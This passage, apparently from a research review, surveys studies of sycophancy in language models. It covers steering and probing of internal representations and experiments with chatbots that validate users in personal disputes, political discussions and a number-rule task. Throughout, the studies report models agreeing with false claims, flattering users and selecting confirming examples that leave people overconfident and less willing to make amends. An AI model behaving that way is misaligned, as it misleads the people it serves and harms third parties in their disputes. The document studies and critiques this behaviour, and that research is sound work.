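
The divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical, stayed close to 0 through the early and middle layers and rose sharply near the end. Wang and colleagues put the peak for Llama at about layer 23 in one part of the paper and at layer 32 in another. Because both layers come after the shift at layer 19, they conclude that sycophancy starts as a change in the preferred answer and then becomes a deeper change in representation.

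That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The divergence is calculated from the logit lens's predictions, so it measures how much the predicted answers differ. A model that represented the subject exactly as before but was about to give a different letter would also show a high divergence in its last layers.

Their causal test has a similar weakness. It used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. When the researchers copied Llama's layer 32 activations from runs without a user opinion into runs with one, agreement with the user fell by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. But layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so this comes close to copying the finished answer. It would change the model's output even if the opinion had not changed how the model represented the subject.

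### Who holds the opinion

If a model treats an opinion as evidence, an expert's opinion should move it more than a beginner's. Wang and colleagues found almost no such difference when users described their own expertise. Changing "I believe" to "they believe" had a much larger effect, lowering agreement by about 14 percentage points on average. Because the activations for beginners and experts largely overlapped, the researchers conclude that models do not represent the user's authority at all.

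Their own results on other people's opinions complicate this. The table shows how often the four models trained to follow instructions chose the wrong answer that someone else had suggested.

| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Another person is a beginner | Another person is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
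| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

All four models agreed more with experts than with beginners when the opinion belonged to someone other than the user, so they must be able to tell the two apart. A direct statement from the user may already have so much influence that a job title adds nothing.

Shapira and colleagues also report that models changed their answers more when a claim came from a source described as more trustworthy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that flattery and appeals to status were the strongest triggers of sycophantic replies, and that different kinds of social pressure worked through different parts of the model. A model may be weighing evidence when it agrees with a professor, but not when it agrees because of a compliment.

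### Agreeing with a true claim and with a false one

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it agrees with a false claim and when it agrees with a true one. They call it *sycophantic agreement* when the model gives the same wrong answer as the user, such as 5 for 18 − 12, and *genuine agreement* when both give the right answer, 6.

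"Genuine" here means only that the claim is true. If a user counted on their fingers and a model had memorised the sum, their agreement on 6 would be genuine in this sense, although they reached it in different ways.

To exclude mistakes made from ignorance, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the user gave no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer and appear in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies. The questions covered arithmetic, the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and other simple facts.

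For each behaviour, they found a direction by subtracting one average from another:

w = average of h where the behaviour is present − average of h where it is absent

Here h stands for the activations at the end of a reply. For sycophantic agreement, the second average includes all other replies, both genuine agreement and disagreement.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical from layer 2 to layer 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the directions were almost at right angles. They moved partly back together from layer 30 onwards. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same early overlap and later separation.

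Early layers seem to encode whether a reply agrees with the user, and later layers whether that agreement is sycophantic or genuine. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier using early layers could tell agreement from disagreement almost perfectly, but it labelled 42% of the sycophantic replies as genuine. With late layers, it mislabelled only 7.5% of them.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the models along each direction. Adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B raised its agreement with false claims by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, while genuine agreement and praise changed by no more than about 1 point on average. The researchers could also steer praise along its own direction. Training a model to flatter users less may therefore leave its agreement with false claims unchanged.

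The effects were smaller on questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with 49.8% of users' false beliefs. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered this rate to 45.3%, and adding the direction raised it to 52.7%. Agreement with true claims hardly changed. In conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief, adding the direction made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier.

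This is some evidence that a model can agree with a false claim without representing it the way it represents a true one. But the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the reply is true, so the direction may partly reflect whether the reply is false. It probably reflects more than that, because the comparison group included false replies that contradicted a user who was right. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

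Without steering, Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with the false claims in the main experiment, so the activations come from the model processing sycophantic replies that the researchers supplied. The activations could be different when a model generates a sycophantic reply on its own.

The method also works only for claims that are clearly true or false. It could compare a model's agreement that C beats A with its agreement that A beats C, but it could not classify agreement that D beats B, because whether D beats B depends on what the user cares about.

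### Steering against agreement in general

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests a simpler method, which steers a model away from agreement without distinguishing one kind from another. Buchan wrote 50 statements, two opposing ones on each of 25 topics, and presented them to Llama 3 8B as opinions in a casual conversation between friends.

The model agreed every time that cats are better pets than dogs, and 95% of the time that dogs are better pets than cats. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, most of them matters of taste, such as tea or coffee. The model also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books. Testing only the claim that books are better would have made this look like sycophancy, when it was probably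 a stable preference.

Buchan then calculated a steering direction at layer 8, from activations just before the model replied:

v = average of h before disagreeing − average of h before agreeing

Adding twice this vector cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Before steering, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement almost equally often (93% and 96%). Testing only the sycophantic topics would have missed the drop in agreement with facts.

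The activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions. The overlap between these sets of directions was 0.15, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to read a distinction from a model's activations without being able to use it to control the model.

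The difference he found may reflect subject matter more than sycophancy. One set of activations came mostly from statements about topics like pets, drinks and seasons, and the other from statements about topics like vaccines, evolution and the moon landing. The random splits mixed these subjects together, so they don't rule out this explanation.

### Why the two steering results differ

Vennemeyer and colleagues changed agreement with false claims while barely affecting agreement with true ones, but Buchan could not separate the two kinds as cleanly. How each study built its directions may explain much of this difference. Suppose a model's activations contained only two numbers, one for whether it agrees and one for the kind of agreement.

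| Reply | Whether it agrees | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | 1 | 1 |
| Agrees with a true claim | 1 | −1 |
| Disagrees | −1 | 0 |

Suppose also that there are twice as many disagreements as agreements of each kind. To find the direction for agreement with false claims, Vennemeyer and colleagues' method averages all the other replies, which gives (−1/3, −1/3), and subtracts that average from (1, 1) to get (4/3, 4/3). The same calculation for true claims gives (4/3, −4/3). These directions are at right angles, much like the ones from Qwen's layer 25. If the second number were 0 for every reply, both directions would be (4/3, 0), which resembles the early layers.

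Buchan's method subtracts the average agreement, (1, 0), from the average disagreement, (−1, 0), which gives (−2, 0). The second coordinate is 0 because the 1 and −1 for the two kinds of agreement cancel out, so the vector pushes against both kinds equally. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a direction built from mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mixture, so earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" successfully without noticing that it had separate parts.

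Another difference is that Buchan steered at layer 8, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering began to work at about layer 20, where the two kinds of agreement had separated.

None of this explains why steering reduced agreement so much more on the sycophantic topics. The same steering might reverse a weak preference for tea but not a firm answer about the shape of the Earth. Consistent with this explanation, steering reduced agreement more on topics where the model more readily agreed with both sides (the correlation was 0.88 across the original topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones). Buchan accepts that agreeing with both sides may reflect shallow agreement as much as sycophancy. He also suggests that the effect may build up while the model writes its reply, or that the distinction exists in individual attention heads and is diluted when the model combines their outputs.

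Agreement also depended heavily on the prompt. When Buchan stopped asking the model to talk like a friend, its agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, because it declined to endorse either side. Someone who praises cats to one friend and dogs to another may have no strong view about pets. The model's agreement with both sides could be equally superficial, with no change in how it represents cats or dogs.

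Buchan studied one small model closely. On Mistral 7B, the same kind of steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. That drop was too small to test whether the steering affected the two kinds of agreement differently.

### When a conversation changes what a model represents as true

A direction is useful for reading a model's activations only if it keeps the same meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers from false ones, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They supplied both answers to each question and read the activations while the model processed "Yes" or "No", so they could see how it represented an answer it would not have given itself.

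When a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers, the researchers' first probe soon scored the false answers higher for "factuality" than the true ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer expected in context, which is usually the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, to find a direction that would separate true answers from false ones in both settings.

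They summarised the probe's results as a margin:

margin = Σ (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A question adds 5 to the margin if the probe scores the true answer 3 and the false one −2, and subtracts 5 if those scores are swapped.

The researchers then gave Gemma transcripts of conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, a model described the spiritual power of chakras (centres of energy in some spiritual traditions) and eventually claimed to be a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions about its topic had become negative, meaning the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The margin for unrelated facts stayed positive.

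Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% before the conversation to 0% after it, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

The chakra conversation is the clearer case because the answers to some of the consciousness questions are disputed. But neither conversation isolates sycophancy. The transcripts included the model's side, so Gemma may have been staying consistent with what it had apparently said rather than deferring to the user. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the effect did not depend on who wrote the transcript.

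### Playing a part

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing. In one script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's scores flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side, which would be odd if the conversation had given it a lasting new belief. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user asked the model to review its replies and the model criticised them. The scores moved back towards the true answers, though not all the way.

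Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of related facts barely changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. This suggests that the effect depends on whether the model makes a claim as itself or as the author of an obvious fiction. But the comparison covered only a few conversations and two stories, so other differences between the texts could be responsible.

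Vennemeyer and colleagues found that activations could distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. But after a long conversation, a probe may classify the false claim as true. This makes it harder to argue that a model always retains the right answer when it gives a sycophantic one. A researcher who used the probe to check whether the model "knew better" would wrongly conclude that it didn't.

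The model still has the knowledge. Its parameters stay the same during a conversation, so it would answer the same question correctly in a new one. The conversation changes the representation that the model builds from its parameters and the text so far. A single opinion from the user may change little beyond the answer, but a long conversation can reorganise how the model represents the topic until the conversation ends or changes direction.

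People do something similar when they talk about Sherlock Holmes. They accept for the conversation that he lives in Baker Street, but can still say that he never existed. The probe might likewise be detecting the conversation's common ground, although Lampinen and colleagues did not test this.

These changes also affect steering. The researchers found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when they were asked on their own. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made it more likely to answer "no". In the conversation about consciousness, a direction of this kind had similar effects before and after. A developer who tests a steering method only on isolated questions could miss that it has the opposite effect in some long conversations. The smallest version of Gemma that the researchers tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little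 change in its representations, so larger models may be more prone to the problem.

### What models assume a user wants

A model's reply also depends on what it assumes the user is asking for. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the likely aims of people who had written about personal problems and disputes. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers.

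The researchers also had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support, wants information or is in the right. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of Llama 8B and Llama 70B. When they steered the models towards assuming that users wanted validation or emotional support, the replies generally became more validating and less direct. Steering the models towards assuming that users wanted information or practical help generally made the replies less validating. It also made the models question users' framing slightly more often.

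Steering a model towards assuming that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more evasive, which Cheng and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that a model that assumes the opposite may give more opinionated and therefore more direct answers.

Steering these assumptions had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy. It might change a model's reply to someone who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their landlord, but it would be less likely to stop the model from agreeing that C is better than A.

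Cheng and colleagues do not claim to have found a single internal state for each assumption. A probe for "wants emotional support" may partly detect emotional language, and another property of the activations could cause both the assumption and the validating reply. Still, when an instruction to make a particular assumption was added, the outputs of nearly all the probes shifted in the expected direction, so the probes detect more than the wording of the original message.

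The assumptions may be reasonable for people writing to other people. Participants thought the writers of 50 posts from the Reddit forum about personal disputes were mainly seeking reassurance or emotional support in 68% of cases. When other participants imagined putting the same questions to an AI system, they expected such support in 54%. For a set of statements written to seek validation indirectly, the figures were 94% and 58%. Cheng and colleagues infer that models trained on conversations between people fail to adjust to what users expect from AI.

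Some of the gap could come from the two groups answering slightly different questions. One group judged what somebody else was seeking, while the other imagined asking the question themselves and said what they would expect from an AI system. People may also expect less support from an AI system than they would like. Since 54% is still a majority, a model that assumes a person describing a dispute wants support will often be right. The study also didn't compare models trained on different kinds of conversation, so it can't show that training on human conversation causes the gap.

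These assumptions are a kind of user model, but they concern what the user wants from the reply. A model could correctly infer that someone wants reassurance about choosing flat D but fail to infer that they chose it because it was quiet.

### Measuring the user as well

Wang and colleagues simulated the user with one or two sentences before a multiple-choice question. Vennemeyer and colleagues and Buchan also used invented users, and Lampinen and colleagues used transcripts. Cheng and colleagues asked real people what a writer was seeking, but did not ask how they organised the problem themselves. None of these studies can therefore show that a model's representation came to resemble the user's.

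To test whether a model has adopted a user's representation, a researcher could ask the user to rate how alike several flats are, then calculate the same similarities from the model's activations before and after the user states a ranking. If the user cares about noise, a model that has done so should come to treat flats with similar noise levels as more alike. If the model changed its ranking but those flats were no more alike in its activations, it probably changed only what it said. The researcher would also have to repeat the measurement in a new conversation and include flats the user had not mentioned, because a model role-playing agreement might change its representation of only the flats under discussion.

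## Experiments on how users read a model's agreement

Users can't inspect a model's activations, so they have to judge from its replies whether it has understood them, and they may judge wrongly. Several research teams have varied how much a chatbot agrees with people and then asked those people what they thought of it. Batzner and colleagues found that tests of sycophancy had not measured how people perceive a model's replies, and these experiments fill part of that gap.

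Suppose Hana left her friend Tess out of a weekend trip because the cottage had only four beds. She asks a chatbot whether that was wrong, and it replies that it wasn't. The chatbot may be treating the problem as she does, as a question of beds. It may have reached the same verdict for a different reason, by treating invitations as a matter of free choice. Or it may be agreeing because she seemed to want it to. In any of these cases, Hana sees only a reassuring reply and could come away feeling understood.

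### Siding with the user in a dispute

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about personal disputes, all of which the forum had blamed on the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

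The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of the forum posts and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what the writer had done. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute of their own with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The model was told to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored when the reply took their side, on scales from 1 to 7.

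| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or from an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted an endorsing model 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports slightly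 different figures that still circulate. In that version, models endorsed users 50% more than people did, and there were two experiments with 1,604 participants. The published version adds the experiment about who the reply seemed to come from.

All three experiments compare a reply that took the user's side with one that took the other side. The researchers did not include a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as mild endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives a hint of this. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot. A single conversation with the agreeing one did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. These outcomes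 differ from feeling in the right, though, so both findings can be true.

It is also unclear which participants' judgment the live chats distorted. The forum had condemned the writers in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the participants' real disputes. If Hana did nothing wrong, the chatbot that misled her would be the one that called her conduct unacceptable.

The experiments also measure only what agreement does to people, whatever produced it.

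### Political opinions and perceived bias

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Short conversations with chatbots that validated people's views made those views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased.

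A validating chatbot supports whatever its user believes, so two people with opposite views on gun control could hear opposite arguments from it and each find it unbiased.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The second used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics. In both, some people talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs instead, the kind of baseline that the dispute experiments lacked. The work was still an unreviewed preprint in January 2026.

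The third experiment separated the effects of facts from those of validation. Some chatbots gave participants facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with them. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. So a user who has learned to discount flattery may still be swayed by one-sided facts.

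Participants who had talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This effect may not be general. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, three weeks of agreeable conversations about personal matters had no significant effect on how people compared themselves with the average person.

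People may already experience ordinary chatbots as agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a chatbot with an objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. Their ratings of the default chatbot did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions.

### How examples can confirm a wrong guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how one-sided evidence could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They imagine a person trying to discover a rule. Based on what the person has seen so far, d₀, the person gives each possible rule h a probability p(h|d₀). The person then picks a rule h* in proportion to these probabilities and tells it to a chatbot, which replies with an example, d.

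An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its example from the world. The person then updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h|d₀, d) ∝ p(d|h) × p(h|d₀)

After n examples, the logarithm of the probability they give to a rule is, apart from a constant:

log p(h|d₀) + Σ log p(dᵢ|h)

As the examples accumulate, the sum favours the rule that best predicts what actually happens. If the person is considering the true rule, its probability approaches 1.

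A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from p(d|h*), the examples one would expect if the person's guess were right. The person doesn't know this and updates as before. To see where that leads on average, Batista and Griffiths sum over every rule the person might have picked and every example they might then have seen:

Σ p(h|d₀, d) × p(d|h*) × p(h*|d₀) = p(h|d₀)

The two sides are equal because the overall chance of seeing a given example, Σ p(d|h*) × p(h*|d₀), is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. These terms cancel, leaving Σ p(d|h) × p(h|d₀). The probabilities of all possible examples under any one rule add up to 1, so the result is p(h|d₀), the person's starting belief in that rule. A large group of such people would be no closer to the truth after talking to the chatbot.

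Each individual, however, becomes more confident. Suppose the true rule is "even numbers", but Hana thinks "even numbers rising by two" is equally likely. She guesses the second rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example. If one in ten sets of three even numbers rises by two, such an example is ten times as likely under her guess as under the true rule. Her confidence in the wrong rule therefore rises from 0.50 to 10/11, or about 0.91. A second such example raises it to 0.99 and a third to 0.999.

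The two results are compatible. In a group of 200 people who start out like Hana, half guess that the numbers rise by two, and after one example they all give this wrong rule a probability of 0.91. The other 100 guess "even numbers". About 90 of them see an example that rules out the wrong rule, while 10 happen to see one that rises by two and also move to 0.91. The group's average probability for the wrong rule is therefore still (110 × 10/11) / 200 = 0.50. If the chatbot had ignored everyone's guesses, about 180 of the 200 would have ruled out the wrong rule after one example.

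This can happen even if Hana has no bias towards her own idea, because she mistakenly treats the examples as a fair sample. If she knew that the chatbot would offer 8-10-12 whatever the true rule was, she would ignore the example and stay at 0.50. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model with a similar result, in which a chatbot validates increasingly bold versions of a hunch and even an ideal reasoner ends up deluded.

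### A number game with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Every participant saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. They stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence and they repeated this, for three rounds in all.

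The researchers varied how GPT-5.1 chose the sequences. In the default version, it had no instructions about which ones to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

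People who saw random sequences were about five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the default chatbot. They also became much less sure of their guesses, while users of the default chatbot became slightly surer of guesses that were nearly always wrong. The rises in confidence were far smaller than in Hana's case, perhaps because people started out confident. The random group's confidence fell by an average of 57 points, so it must have started at an average of 57 or higher.

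In one planned comparison, more people found the rule with contradicting sequences than with confirming ones, but, contrary to expectation, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). A sequence that contradicts one wrong guess may still fit another. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "rising by two" but still fits "rising even numbers".

Batista and Griffiths describe the default chatbot as equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. For discovery rates, though, they counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when both rates are below 10%.

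More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If those who left were the most confused, the random sequences look more helpful than they were. But even if 16% of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule, so dropout probably doesn't explain the gap with the default chatbot.

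A fifth version of GPT-5.1 had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This result doesn't suggest that praise made the rule harder to find. The choice of examples seems to be what matters, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the political conversations. All the sequences were true examples of the rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without telling them anything false.

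Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a guess as a request for verification and look for examples that support it, so the default chatbot's answers may not reflect a tendency to please users. They also acknowledge that the task is abstract and low-stakes. Someone with a firm political view might be harder to sway than someone guessing about numbers.

### Feeling understood

Psychologists call the sense of experiencing something the same way as another person *shared reality*. This sense can be mistaken. Hana and Karim would have had it when they settled on calling a basket "the beehive", even if one was thinking of its shape and the other of the straw.

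The five main studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* measured the closely related feeling of being understood. They involved 3,075 people, most of whom discussed a personal matter with a chatbot. The sycophantic version was instructed to agree with and support the user's views, while the neutral version was instructed to stay impartial and present several perspectives. Both had the same instructions about tone and style.

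In one study, 391 people rated the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored about half a standard deviation higher on emotional support, defined as understanding and care, and higher still on recognising people's strengths. Scores for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly.

Another study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those assigned a chatbot talked to it every other day. From the start, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and the difference grew. Neither chatbot had any memory of earlier conversations, so the difference could not have grown because the chatbot was learning more about the user over time. Perhaps people became better at explaining themselves, or more comfortable.

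Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a 7-point scale, but this gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. In a further study, 592 people who had just talked to one of the chatbots thought about discussing the same matter with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take a little more effort to make that person understand.

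The researchers asked people how understood they felt but did not measure what the chatbot had understood, so the results don't show that the sycophantic chatbot understood people less well than they thought. A reply that repeats Hana's reasons for leaving Tess out may reflect a better grasp of her view than one that lists general considerations about friendship.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. In it, clarifying questions made people feel better understood whether or not the answer met their requirements. But meeting requirements is much narrower than sharing a representation. A fuller test would have the chatbot predict what Hana would have done if the cottage had had a fifth bed, and compare the accuracy of such predictions with how understood she felt.

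### Perceived and actual alignment in spoken conversation

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, recorded both how aligned people felt with a model and what the model had said to them. "Alignment" here concerns opinions, so it is closer to convergence than to representational alignment. Most of the 616 participants, all in the United Kingdom, spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model had instructions to defend one of these positions or no instructions about which side to take. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

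People's opinions moved towards the position the model was assigned to argue. Compared with the control group, they moved 0.96 points on an 11-point scale when that position was "not far enough" and 0.38 points when it was "too far". When the model had no assigned position, they moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then classified a conversation as sycophantic if GPT-4o had reinforced the user's opinion without any real challenge. Disagreement softened until it had little force did not count as a real challenge. By this standard, 98% of the conversations without an assigned position were sycophantic, as were about 87% of those with one.

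People whose conversations were sycophantic did not change their opinions significantly more or less than others. But they felt more aligned with the model, felt better after the conversation and found the model more persuasive. This suggests that people can feel a model is on their side even while it argues against them.

In the transcripts, when the model argued that feminism has gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 91.7% of the people who already agreed but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. With the rest, it tended to change the subject or reframe the point. When it argued the opposite, it engaged with most people's reasons whether they agreed or not. Yet its persuasiveness ratings did not differ significantly between the two positions. People did notice some difference, because they felt less aligned with the model that argued "too far" than with the one that had no assigned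 position.

Of the measures in these experiments, whether a model engaged with the user's reasons comes closest to testing whether it followed the user's thinking. Engaging with those reasons is not the same as sharing the user's representation, but a model that doesn't address them gives little sign of having understood them.

The link between sycophancy and feeling aligned is only a correlation. People with mild opinions may be easier to agree with and readier to feel that the model agrees. The definition of sycophancy also includes reinforcing the user's opinion, which is close to what the users were rating. Frantzi and colleagues report that sycophancy made more difference to how aligned people felt when the model was assigned a position to defend. That claim is fragile because it relies on a comparison with conversations in which the model had no assigned position, and only about three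 of those were not sycophantic.

### Why agreement might feel like understanding

The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so their results are good evidence that agreement from a chatbot makes people feel understood, though how it does so is less certain.

People may infer a shared view from a shared verdict because checking further takes effort. Between friends, this inference is often reasonable. A friend who tells Hana that she did nothing wrong probably knows Tess and has heard about the cottage, so the friend could have disagreed. A chatbot instructed to agree would have said the same about almost anything.

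In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues also found that replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's perspective. A reply that discusses beds and never mentions how Tess felt may be perspective sycophancy, or the model may share Hana's representation. Either way, the omission could make Hana feel both understood and in the right, but no experiment has varied whether a reply leaves out the other person's perspective while holding the verdict constant.

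Perceived objectivity is a third possible explanation. The adviser's endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who saw it as more objective. However, the researchers measured this perception but did not manipulate it, and in the political conversations, agreement made a chatbot seem less biased. Perceived objectivity might therefore be a result of agreement as well as a reason people believe it. In the preprint of the dispute experiments, people described the endorsing and condemning chatbots as objective about equally often, which suggests this impression would not help them tell the two apart.

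A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. Whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to those outcomes either, although they trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

The three-week study also examined why people who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take their problems to it. By its estimates, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and feeling good for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they must overlap. Someone who enjoys a conversation is likely to say that it helped and that they felt understood, and a questionnaire can't easily show which feeling came first.

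### When a user wants affirmation

A user may reasonably want support more than an assessment. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* about the dispute experiments, accepts that training on users' preferences encourages sycophancy but questions how the researchers measured it. Meng points out that people flatter one another too, and that strangers' forum comments may be a poor guide to how they behave face to face (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathetic, and fewer people might use it.

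In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers concede that the right comparison depends on the role a user expects an AI system to play. An editor, an adviser and a neutral outsider should not all agree equally often. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as a neutral source. It is still unknown whether Hana's friends would side with her as often as the models did.

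What people say they want from AI differs from what they choose after trying it. When 228 people described what support they would value, they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but practical advice about equally from either. Yet when 500 other people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it was easiest to talk to and understood them best. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

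Some people who preferred the sycophantic chatbot may therefore have known they were choosing comfort over objectivity. That is a fair choice, so their preference wasn't necessarily a mistake. This doesn't apply to people who believed the agreeable chatbot was the unbiased one, as many did in the political conversations.

Researchers at MIT are studying when sycophancy helps people and when it worsens their decisions. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that they distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which adds flattery or reassurance. The researchers suggest that people with less confidence, such as some new employees, may benefit from more verbal sycophancy, while others may want only the facts. Their ongoing experiment varies the level of both kinds and measures how far people's opinions move and how good their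 decisions are.

The dispute experiments suggest that a chatbot can sound supportive without changing its verdict, since warm critical replies worked about as well as cold critical ones. A chatbot could tell Hana that her reason was understandable and that Tess may still have felt hurt. Hana might enjoy that less than simple agreement, because people enjoyed validation in the political conversations.

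When a user is developing a story, the task often requires the model to follow their lead, as Batista and Griffiths note of creative work. A quarrel is different because it involves someone else. If Hana wants comfort after an argument with Tess, an affirming reply gives her what she asked for. If she wants to know whether to apologise, the same reply may make her less likely to do so, and Tess has had no chance to give the chatbot her side.
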